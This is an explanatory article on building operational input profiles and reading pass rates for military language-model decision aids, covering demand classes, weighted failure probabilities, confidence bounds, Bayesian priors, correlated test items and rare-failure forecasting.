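# Operational input profiles for military language-model decision aids

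## What an operational profile is, and what a military decision aid receives

An operational profile describes the inputs a program will receive in use and how often each kind will occur. Software engineers write one so that they can test the program on realistic inputs and estimate how often it will fail in practice. The concept belongs to software reliability engineering, and its best-known advocate was John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traced it to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues, and said its original purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible so that the reliability figures would be realistic too.

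Armed forces now give their staffs decision aids built on language models, which are very different from the telephone software Musa worked on. A decision aid is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who then decides. A language model is a program, trained on very large quantities of text, that produces text in reply to text. In a decision aid, it answers officers' questions, condenses documents and puts sensor reports into words. Anyone who buys or fields such an aid wants to know how often it will be wrong, and testers usually report the share of test items it answered acceptably. That share predicts errors in the field only if the test items resemble what officers will actually send, and it is not obvious how to describe those inputs when the program accepts any text.

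### Demands, failures and pass rates

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, pointed out that all but the most trivial programs have far more distinct inputs than anyone could try, so testers must sample them. Changing a single bit out of thousands may turn an input that works into one that fails. They divided a program's operation into runs, each of which turns one set of inputs into one set of outputs. A failure occurs when a run's outputs do not conform to the requirements, and a fault is the defect in the code that a programmer must correct. When a language model writes a wrong summary, there is seldom a line of code to correct, so the concept of failure carries over to language models better than that of fault.

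A demand is one unit of use on which an aid can succeed or fail. For a cash machine, a demand is one transaction, but for a language model the boundary is less clear. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a billing dispute that a customer may need several exchanges to settle. The assessor then has to decide where the task starts and ends, what the system retains between tasks, and how to count a conversation that the customer abandons. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, note that when software has memory, "input" may have to mean everything the program has received since its last reset. Their method avoids the problem by assuming that every task begins in a fresh session.

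The failure rate depends on whether each reply or the whole conversation counts as one demand. Suppose a staff officer asks for a summary, then asks which units it covers, then asks for a shorter version for the commander. If each reply fails 2% of the time, independently of the others, about 5.9% of these conversations will contain a failure. Independence is doubtful here, since a mistake in the first reply tends to carry into the next two. Failure rates are therefore hard to compare unless we know whether they count replies or conversations.

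Defining failure also takes a stated requirement and a scoring procedure, meaning the rule, person or program that decides whether an output failed. The procedure can be simple when there is a record of the correct answer. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested language models on reading the official hazard codes for chemical substances from a European regulator's web pages, and scored an output as correct only when its set of codes exactly matched the regulator's record. An intelligence summary has no such record to match. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred, because human raters disagree and language models used as judges have biases, including one related to answer length. The requirement must also specify how to treat a reply that declines to answer, because "insufficient information" may be the best possible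 output or a useless one for an officer with four minutes to brief a general.

A pass rate is the share of test demands on which the system did not fail. An aid that handles 959 of 1,000 test items acceptably has a pass rate of 95.9%, which describes only those 1,000 items. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the aid will fail on a demand drawn at random from the operational profile, that is, from use. Musa and Ackerman connected the two measures by having testers choose test cases in proportion to their frequencies in the profile. Statisticians advising on military procurement wanted the same foundation. A paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) defined the population for software testing as all possible scenarios of use, each with its accurate frequency, and required the description to cover infrequent and exceptional scenarios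 as well as typical ones.

### One program, two users

Musa's wording varied over the years. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called the profile "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used"; the 1989 article with Ackerman had described it as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Teaching slides by Musa (1999) show what one looks like on paper, for a telephone call-forwarding product. A voice call that the recipient answers, with no pager involved, has probability 0.18. The same call unanswered has 0.17, and a fax call has 0.15. The list continues until the probabilities add up to 1. (Musa had a five-step method for arriving at such a list.)

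The call-forwarding product has a menu of operations, and its profile gives a probability for each. A language model has in effect one operation, taking in text and returning text, so a profile in Musa's format would have a single row with probability 1 and would be uninformative. The differences that matter are all in the text, so whoever writes a profile for such an aid has to create the rows by grouping demands that are similar enough to treat as one kind, such as "summarise a formatted report". These groups are called demand classes.

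An operational profile describes a program's users as much as the program itself, so the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. If a program mishandles fax calls and nothing else, an office that never sends faxes will never see it fail. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. How often a user sees failures depends on how often their work triggers a fault, and the number of faults is a poor guide to that.

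Language models show the same dependence on a larger scale. Zhao cites results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and 10% the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the opposite mix, about 59% would be. Both these mixes and those in the original experiment are illustrations, not measurements of real use.

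Military units already differ in this way. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on a US Army brigade that took language models through a demanding April exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its staff found them useful for a number of tasks but did not use them to develop courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander, because the commander thought the models do not really understand three-dimensional space. In contrast, an article on DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, describes the 41st Field Artillery Brigade's pilot of CamoGPT, a language model available on the Secret-level network, to produce courses of action for targeting. Even if the two brigades used the same software, their operational profiles would differ, and a single failure figure could not apply to both.

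### The weighted sum

Once the demands fall into classes, the profile reduces to a short list of weights, one for each class, that add up to 1. The failure probability per demand is then a weighted average:

p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here wᵢ is the share of demands in use that belong to class i, and fᵢ is the failure rate within that class. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, give this formula for software that answers requests over a network. It holds for any program if the classes do not overlap and together cover everything the program will receive.

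In a small example, Tunctürk and colleagues sorted their chemicals into those with a single hazard statement and those with several, and weighted the two classes 0.20 and 0.80. One of their models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, failed none of 18 runs in the first class and 7 of 69 in the second. The formula gives a weighted failure rate of 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 0.101, or about 8.1%. Their fuller statistical analysis, which allows for uncertainty about what to assume before testing, gives a range of 8.2% to 12.6%. The data cover only nine substances, each submitted ten times, and all seven failures came from one of them. The weights have even less support, because the team chose them without using any record of use.

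Each fᵢ is an average over all the inputs in its class. Pietrantuono and colleagues split the profile into two layers, the probability of each class and the probability of each input within it. They argue that with limited observation, an assessor may estimate the class probabilities quite accurately but cannot hope to estimate the probability of every input. Assessors commonly make a convenient assumption instead, for instance that all inputs in a class are equally likely, which may be wrong. This may do little harm in ordinary software. A calculator gives the same answer to "17+25" however many spaces the user types. Language models have no such guarantee. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats that meant the same thing. Two testers can agree on a class and its weight but still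 measure very different failure rates, because one writes prompts in the style of a manual and the other writes them as a tired captain would.

### What the aid receives

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes military decision support systems as software that uses various AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information. Systems built around a language model receive inputs through three channels: prompts that people type, documents that people attach or software retrieves, and sensor reports that other software has turned into text or structured messages. A single demand often uses all three.

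Typed prompts are the most familiar channel. In August 2026 the Pentagon put ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, on its GenAI.mil portal for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). A general-purpose chat window sets almost no limit on what a user may ask, but other tools are narrower. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, an Army chatbot that recruiters ask which waiver an applicant needs or how to process it. One could list most of the topics recruiters raise, but hardly all the ways they phrase them.

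Documents arrive because a user attaches them or because the software fetches them. Software usually fetches them through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages close in meaning to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a system that uses this technique to place passages of doctrine beside an analyst's images. Retrieval makes the document collection part of the input, so the same question can give the model a different input after new reports are loaded. Staff Sgt. Star draws on a curated set of approved Army material, so the people who maintain that set control which documents can be retrieved. US Central Command has much less control over the documents it receives. According to AFCEA, a professional association for military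 communications, the command uses language models to help officers review which documents it may disclose to foreign partners, and its technology chief said those officers had been "drowning in documentation".

Sensor reports reach the model less directly. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled command system, brings sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where users identify targets and weigh responses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. The feeds include drone video and satellite imagery, and the Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Some sensor data is converted into words before any language model is involved. The US Army's 4th Infantry Division has been training recognition software to produce labels such as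 "That's a tank," its commander's phrase in ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*. Because such a label is already text, a language model can take it in alongside a patrol report and a weather message.

Errors also travel along this route. Tunctürk and colleagues warn that one component in a chain may pass on a wrong but well-formed result, which the next may then repeat. If the recognition software labels a farm vehicle a tank, and the language model accurately summarises a message reporting a tank, the summary is faithful to the message but false. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the requirement is for the summary to match the message or the situation in the field. An assessor who tests only the language model, on clean messages, will measure whether its summaries match the messages.

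Public figures on volume are a weak guide to the inputs that military decision aids receive. Officials told Terrill that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, but it is unclear how many of those pages pass through a language model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, lists Maven among US initiatives that use them but marks the entry "inferred". It marks as "explicit" the hosting of Anthropic's Claude on a cloud for classified work, where the model supports intelligence summaries. The study also notes that Britain has trialled tools for combining intelligence sources and that China has made AI in military planning a priority, but it gives no figures on use for either.

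### Who acts on the output

The reader of the output is a commander, an analyst or a staff officer or, in uses further from combat, a recruiter or a disclosure reviewer. The air-operations study treats such models as support tools and leaves accountability and control with the human. An output can therefore fail without causing harm if the reader notices the error. The failure probability per demand includes the failures that the reader catches. To estimate how often a wrong output shapes a decision, an assessor also needs the probability that the reader misses the error. Tunctürk and colleagues accordingly treat a human reviewer as one more component with its own failure probability. The reader's chance of missing an error is unlikely to be constant. In an experiment that Zhao describes, participants overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions, so readers may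 be least likely to catch errors where the aid is weakest.

### A running example

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A brigade command post uses a language model for four classes of demand. Routine summaries condense a single formatted report. Questions across several documents require the model to combine, say, a logistics return with two patrol reports. Conflicting sensor reports might disagree about whether a bridge is standing. The last class is input that contains corrupted text or content an adversary has planted.

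| Demand class | Weight | Failure rate | Weight × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summaries | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Questions across several documents | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Conflicting sensor reports | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Reports with corrupted or planted content | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| All demands | 100% | | 4.1% |

The overall failure probability is 4.1% per demand, so the brigade should expect about 41 failures in 1,000 demands. Only seven of them would come from the routine summaries that make up most of the work, while 24 would come from the two rarest classes, which account for a tenth of the demands. Because officers will mostly see the aid do routine work, which it gets right 99 times in 100, everyday experience will make it look more reliable than it is.

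The table's two middle columns, the failure rates and the weights, come from different sources. A tester can measure the failure rates in the laboratory, for example by writing 500 sets of conflicting sensor reports, running them, scoring the outputs and counting the failures. The result is only as good as the 500 cases are typical of their class. The weights depend on the brigade, its war and its enemy, so laboratory work can't produce them. Even a complete record of past use might not, because someone has to sort the record into classes. Tunctürk and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. They had sorted their chemicals by the number of hazard statements in the official record. A log of incoming requests would not contain those statements, so they concluded that sorting one would require a substitute such as molecular size. The problem is worse for planted reports, because an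 adversary writes them to look genuine, and whoever sorted the log would count the successful ones as routine summaries.

The 4.1% thus depends on a column of assumed weights. Can anyone supply those weights for a real military aid, and if not, what does the aid's pass rate mean?

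## What a pass rate proves when the test sample matches real use

If someone could supply the brigade's weights, along with the wordings and documents its officers really use, a tester could draw items at random from the true profile, and the pass rate would be direct evidence about failures in the field. The strength of that evidence would still depend on how many items the tester draws and whether their results are independent.

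### How many tests a claim needs

Imagine an aid that passes all n of its test items. If its failure probability per demand is p, one item passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent items all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

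If an aid passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. The 95% describes the method. If testers ran 300 tests on each of many aids with failure rates above 1%, fewer than one in twenty aids would pass every test. The 95% is not the probability that this particular aid's failure rate is below 1%, which no one can calculate without some assumption about the aid before testing.

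Each additional decimal place in the claim multiplies the work by ten. The table is based on the assumption that a qualified officer needs ten minutes to judge each output.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on less than 1% of demands | 299 | 50 hours |
| Fails on less than 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| Fails on less than 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

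The last row is about two and a half years of work for one officer.

A failure during the test does not rule out the 1% claim, but the tester then needs more items to support it, 473 with one failure and 628 with two. When failures are common, the bound lies a little above the observed rate. For example, an aid that fails 41 of 1,000 items has an observed rate of 4.1% and a bound of about 5.3%. A buyer should compare the bound with the requirement. Zhao gives a hypothetical case in which the estimated failure rate is 1.8%, the requirement is 2.5% and the bound is 2.9%. Because the bound is above the requirement, the evidence does not support acceptance, but it does not prove that the true failure rate is above 2.5% either.

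Requiring a test with no failures also rejects good aids. An aid that fails on 0.5% of demands, half the rate that a 1% requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. US defence testers plan for this by controlling both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. *DOT&E Reliability Course* (Avery, Bell and colleagues, 2016), taught to staff of the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, gives an example in which the requirement is a mean of 200 hours between failures. To hold both risks to 20%, the programme has to aim for a mean of 300 hours.

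Random sampling also gives little information about rare classes. In the hypothetical brigade, 300 items drawn from the profile would include about 210 routine summaries and only six reports with corrupted or planted content. If all 300 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1% overall but 39% for the corrupted or planted reports.

### Prior beliefs and very high claims

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which is how likely the assessor thought each possible failure rate was before testing, and updates it with the test results. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, derived formulas that combine random test results with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the failure probability.

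The standard calculation uses a prior in the form of a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After n clean tests, the expected failure probability is a / (a + b + n). An assessor who considers every failure rate equally likely sets a and b to 1, which gives 1 / (n + 2), or 0.33% after 300 clean tests. The 95% bound is then 0.99%, almost the same as before.

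A different prior can give a very different answer. An assessor who sets a to 1 and b to 9,999 expects a failure rate of 0.01% before seeing any results. After 300 tests without a failure, the expected rate is 0.0097%, and nearly all of that estimate comes from the prior. Choosing the two numbers is hard enough that *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure* is devoted to the problem.

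Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used the same reasoning to show how little testing can establish when requirements are extreme. Civil airliners, for example, must have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours. It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. To reach a median of a billion hours before failure, the program would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. If the target is a million hours and the testers can run only a thousand, the assessor must already believe before testing that the program meets the target. Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion in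 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991).

Littlewood and Strigini also looked for other evidence that could fill the gap. A good record with earlier products helps only a little, because there are usually few of them and no one has a measure of how similar the new product is. Comparing the outputs of several independently written versions also has limited value, because some inputs are hard for every version and the versions tend to fail together. The same objection applies to checking one language model with another. If each fails on 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in 10,000, but an ambiguous report that misleads one may well mislead the other.

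Improving a program by testing and fixing it also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

A staff aid with a human reader does not need to be as reliable as an airliner. The practical limit on the reliability that testing can show is also lower for such an aid, because somebody has to judge whether each intelligence summary is right, while testers can let a flight computer run unattended.

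### From one demand to a whole mission

A staff sends many demands during an operation, so the chance that all of them succeed is much lower than the chance that any one does. If 1% of demands fail independently, the chance that 200 in a row succeed is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the staff would have two failures on average. To have a 90% chance of no failure in 200 demands, the aid would need a failure rate of about 0.053%, and supporting that rate would take 5,687 tests without a failure.

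Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability in a similar way, as the probability of no failures over a stated number of future tasks. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after n clean tests, a Bayesian calculation gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + m + 1) that the next m demands will succeed. After 300 clean tests, the chance of 200 more successes is about 60%. This is higher than the 13% chance at a failure rate of 1% because it averages over all the failure rates that remain plausible, most of which are below 1%.

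If officers catch nine in ten failures of an aid that fails on 1% of demands, uncaught failures occur on 0.1% of demands. The chance of no uncaught failure in 200 demands then rises from 13% to 82%. This assumes the officers stay equally attentive throughout.

Armies already make such conversions for equipment. Avery and colleagues describe a howitzer that must have a 75% probability of completing an 18-hour mission, equivalent to a mean of 62.5 hours between failures. An amphibious vehicle had to have a 0.77 probability of completing any one scenario in its operational mode summary/mission profile, the US military's description of a system's expected missions and conditions. Testing that requirement directly would have taken many full-length missions. The course recommends restating it as a mean of at least 69 hours between aborts, which testers can estimate more easily. It also warns that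 such conversions assume a constant failure rate. For a language model, this would mean that the model is no more likely to fail on the 180th question of a long day than on the first.

### Tests that share a scenario

Testers can save time by writing 100 scenarios and asking 20 questions about each, instead of writing 2,000 unrelated test items. A scenario might be a bundle of reports about one river crossing. Results within a scenario will resemble one another, because a model that misreads which bank a unit is on will probably get several questions wrong.

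Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, which is 0 if the results in a scenario are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m questions per scenario and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent tests that would give the same information is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 2,000 answers come in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 2,000 / 6.7, or about 300, independent answers. If all 2,000 passed, a tester who ignored the grouping would report an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, when the justified bound is about 1%. (The adjustment is only approximate here, because a test with no failures contains no information about how failures cluster.) The tester needs more scenarios, because asking more questions about the same ones hardly helps. With 200 questions on each of the 100 scenarios, the 20,000 answers would be equivalent to 330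 independent ones, and the total could never exceed 333 however many questions were added.

A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme for language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic (not the Miller of the 1992 paper) used three public test sets to compare the ordinary standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average score, with a clustered version that allows for related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which poses 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, and this implies a correlation of about 0.28. For RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

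The adjustment is easy if testers record which items belong together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for computing such intervals, attributes the threefold figure to sampling the same item repeatedly, but in Miller's data it came from questions that shared a passage.

### Running the same prompt again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. Testers sometimes run each prompt many times, which gives a better measurement of those prompts but adds no new ones. Another hundred runs on the nine substances that Tunctürk and colleagues tested, for instance, would show little about a tenth substance.

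Miller separates the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts, some of which are harder than others, from the uncertainty due to randomness in the model's answer to a given prompt. Running each prompt K times reduces only the second, dividing its variance by K. In his worked example, where the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, two runs per prompt reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, so 300 prompts run a thousand times each would give an average no more precise than 900 different prompts run once each.

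A model's temperature controls how freely it departs from its most probable words. Miller advises against lowering it to remove randomness from a test, unless the lower temperature is itself what the tester wants to study. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. An aid may therefore fail at a different rate in the command post than in the laboratory if it runs at different temperatures in the two places.

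### When one answer affects the next

Grouped questions can have related results even if the model sees each one afresh. A long conversation adds another kind of dependence, because the model's input includes its own earlier answers. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a conversation is always in one of a few states that no one can observe directly. Each state has its own success rate, and after each task the conversation either stays in the same state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities.

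The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 tasks from four public test sets, two of reading questions and two of programming problems. They ran all the reading tasks in one conversation and all the programming tasks in another. For Claude's reading tasks, they chose a statistical model with three states, which had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The worst state had a 94% chance of persisting to the next task, which implies bad spells of about 16 tasks on average. The estimated chance of no failures over 20 consecutive tasks was 0.130 for one system and 0.146 for the other.

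If staff conversations behave this way, failures will cluster. An officer might get only correct answers all morning and then mostly wrong ones for an hour, while a colleague with the same average failure rate sees scattered errors. A test campaign could miss these clusters, which is why the researchers argue that assuming failures are independent leads to overconfidence.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues have only weak evidence that such spells occur. In two of the four combinations of system and subject, a single state predicted later results best, which amounts to independence. In the other two, extra states helped only slightly. For Claude's reading tasks, they improved the score for predicting unseen results from −72.43 to −72.22. The researchers also shuffled the order of those results, which should destroy any dependence over time, but the interval for the success rate stayed wide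 (0.228, against 0.218 in the original order). At least some of the extra width therefore seems to come from the flexibility of the statistical model. Tests on artificial data support this reading. When the data had strong dependence built in, the hidden Markov model's estimate was more accurate than that of a model assuming independence. When the data had none, it was less accurate, and its interval was more than five times as wide. The researchers also caution that conversations assembled from test sets are not direct evidence of how context builds up in real use.

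A tester can avoid the problem by starting a fresh session for every item. The results then apply to an officer who also starts a fresh session for every demand, but they are weak evidence about one who keeps the same conversation open through a twelve-hour shift.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or as many as 270 failures in 90,000 demands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to learn more from a small sample. A prompt that passes once may still fail on another run, and researchers can estimate the probability of failure by running the prompt many times or, for a specific output, by reading the probability directly from the model. Small probabilities add up across many prompts. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000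 chance of failing per run, the chance of at least one failure when each is run once is about 63%.

Their method ranks the test prompts by this chance and fits a straight line, on a suitably transformed scale, through the ten highest. It then extends the line to estimate the highest chance among many thousands of prompts. The researchers tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. Samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts served as the test, and 10,000 to 90,000 others represented real use.

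The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts of how often a prompt would exceed a given chance of producing the behaviour were off by a factor of about six on average. These forecasts are imprecise, but they covered behaviours that had not appeared in the test, so the pass rate would have been 100%.

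The approach is better suited to failures that a program can easily detect. In the part of the study closest to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each and had a program look for a keyword in the outputs. A program could also check whether a grid reference in a summary appears in the source report, but detecting that a summary has left out the most important sentence would be much harder. The study also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in the test, and it leaves open how accurate the forecasts remain when users or adversaries change their behaviour.

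### What the arithmetic assumes

The bounds and test numbers hold only under these conditions:

- **Everyone counts demands in the same way.** A bound per reply does not convert into a bound per conversation without further assumptions.
- **The scoring procedure catches every failure.** If it misses one failure in five, 300 clean tests support a rate of about 1.24% instead of 0.99%.
- **The results are independent, or the tester has allowed for the dependence.** This covers shared scenarios, repeated prompts and long conversations.
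- **The aid in the field is the aid that the tester examined.** The model, its instructions, its temperature and its document collection all affect the failure rate.
- **The tester reports every attempt.** An aid with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests cleanly. If a programme office tries ten such aids and reports only the best result, it has about a 40% chance of a clean run to show.
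- **The tests are a random sample from the profile of future use.** The sample has to match how often each class of demand occurs and also how officers word their requests within each class. More tests do not make up for a sample drawn from the wrong profile.

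## Building a profile step by step

Musa's 1993 article starts with the organisations that acquire a system and works down to the tasks the program performs. Its five steps produce a customer profile, a user profile, a system-mode profile, a functional profile and the operational profile itself. Each profile is a list of groups with probabilities that add up to 1. For the hypothetical brigade's aid, the method works tolerably well until the functional profile, because an army knows its organisation better than what its officers will type.

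### Customers, users and modes

A customer group contains organisations that will use the product in the same way. An army programme office buys the aid, but the customer groups are the types of formation that receive it, such as armoured brigades, light brigades and division headquarters. An army can easily count the formations in each group, but a group's weight is its share of demands, which can differ greatly from its share of formations. If ten armoured brigades send 50 demands a day each and five light brigades send 200 each, the light brigades make up a third of the formations but send two thirds of the demands.

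This step was hard for general-purpose software long before language models. *Less understood domains*, a University of Washington lecture slide, contrasts accountants and college students who use the same spreadsheet, and raises the question of whether their usage will change over time. In this respect, a chat window open to a whole defence department is more like a spreadsheet than a telephone exchange.

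The user profile divides each customer group into kinds of user. A handbook from CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, tells assessors to consider job roles and to count everyone who can start an operation, including those who maintain the system. In the command post these would be the intelligence, operations and logistics staff, the watch officer and whoever loads new documents. This step assumes that people in one group use the product alike, which is nearly true of a telephone service because it offers callers few choices. But two intelligence captains with the same job might use the aid quite differently, one pasting in a whole report for a summary and the other typing six words and expecting the aid to find the report.

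A system mode is a condition of use that the assessor analyses separately, such as normal running or overload. The brigade's modes might be planning and fighting. Suppose conflicting sensor reports make up 3% of demands in planning and 18% in fighting, and two thirds of all demands come during planning. Conflicting reports then make up 8% of demands overall, the weight in the brigade's table, but they would make up 18% in a week of continuous fighting. Separate profiles for each mode are more useful than their average if the assessor can tell which mode a demand came from, which is often unclear from the text of the prompt.

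### Functions and operations

The functional profile lists the tasks that users want done, in the users' own terms. In ordinary software the requirements document limits this list, because a program can do only what somebody built, but users of a language model discover functions for themselves. The brigade planned for four classes of demand, but its officers will also ask for a translation of a captured note, a spreadsheet formula or a tactful message to a neighbouring unit.

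An assessor can add a class called "other", but cannot measure its failure rate without deciding what belongs in it. If "other" made up 10% of demands and the four planned classes shared the rest in their old proportions, the overall failure probability could be from 3.7% to 13.7%. To narrow that range, the assessor would have to find out what the extra requests are.

The last step turns functions into operations, the tasks as the program carries them out. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial based on Musa's course material, defines an operation as a major task that the system performs for whoever started it before control returns to the system. As a rough guide, each operation should differ from the others by more than 100 lines of delivered code, so that each test has a good chance of exposing a fault that no other test would find.

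This guide is useless for a language model, which runs every demand through the same code. For the same reason, two tips from CSIAC do not work either. They are to go through a program's menus branch by branch and to combine operations that share input variables.

Tunctürk and colleagues use a statistical criterion instead of the code. They group demands so that those in the same class are equally difficult, using features such as the type of task, the difficulty of the input and whether the evidence needed for an answer is available. This is a sensible substitute but harder to check, because only testing can show whether two demands are equally hard for a model, whereas a programmer can compare the code of two operations before running any tests.

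Musa later rearranged the method so that assessors identify who or what starts operations, list the operations, have experts review the list, estimate how often each operation occurs, and divide each rate by the total to get a probability. CSIAC gives the example of a hypothetical telephone billing system with 154,286 billing operations. Paid residential accounts without a calling plan make up 91,646 of them, a probability of 0.594. The profile has twelve rows, one for every combination of two kinds of service, three calling plans and two payment states. Williams estimates that a profile typically has between 20 and several hundred operations and that each takes about half a staff hour, so a profile with 200 operations would take about 100 staff hours.

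### Why nobody can list every combination

The same approach becomes unmanageable for the command post. Suppose the assessor allows 12 intents (summarise, compare, translate and so on), 15 types of document and four retrieval states, in which the search program finds the right passage, an outdated one, an irrelevant one or nothing. Suppose there are also six sensor feeds, each of which may be current, stale, garbled or absent. The feeds alone have 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations, so the full profile has 12 × 15 × 4 × 4,096, or 2,949,120, rows. At half a staff hour per row, it would take about 1.5 million hours to write. If officers may attach up to three documents, the number of rows rises to about 160 million. Neither row count includes differences in wording.

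Sampling avoids this problem because the number of tests a claim needs does not depend on the number of combinations. A set of 300 clean random tests gives the same bound of 0.99% whether the profile has twelve rows or three million. An assessor who can draw every hundredth demand from real use does not need a list, because combinations will turn up in the sample about as often as they do in use. However, 300 draws can include at most 300 of the 2,949,120 combinations, so the result applies to the average over use and gives almost no information about any particular combination.

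Without real use to draw from, the assessor has to generate the demands, which requires some of the missing probabilities. One way to get them is to assume that the features are independent, as the billing example appears to do. If 80% of accounts are residential, 99% are paid, and the calling plans have shares of 75%, 20% and 5%, multiplying these figures reproduces all twelve rows to within 0.0005. For the command post, assuming independence would reduce the number of probabilities from three million to 55, which a small team could estimate within a week.

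But the features of a demand are related. Suppose 8% of demands concern disagreements between sensor reports, and at least one feed is stale in 10% of demands. If the two were independent, both would occur in 0.8% of demands. If stale feeds cause three quarters of the disagreements, both occur in 6%. A test generator built on the 55 numbers would then produce far too few of these demands, on which the aid is probably weakest. The assessor should therefore estimate the strongest relationships directly, for example by stating how often each intent occurs when a feed is stale.

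### A prompt, a conversation or a planning task

Software engineers have long chosen different units for different products. Williams lists telephone calls, print jobs, pages of output and database queries as possible units, and recommends operations that run quickly, so that testers can run many of them. For a language model, this favours the single prompt, which is quick to test and easy to find in a log. But many prompts mean nothing alone. "And the second one?" is a reasonable message halfway through a conversation, but a tester who samples it without the earlier messages has sampled a different input. A profile of prompts therefore has to include the conversation that came before each one.

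A whole planning task is closest to what the commander cares about, but testing whole tasks takes much more time. If a staff of four takes six hours to plan a river crossing, 299 such tasks would take 7,176 officer-hours, while scoring 299 single outputs would take about 50 hours. The finished plan also reflects both the aid's errors and the officers' corrections, so its failure rate measures the staff and the aid together.

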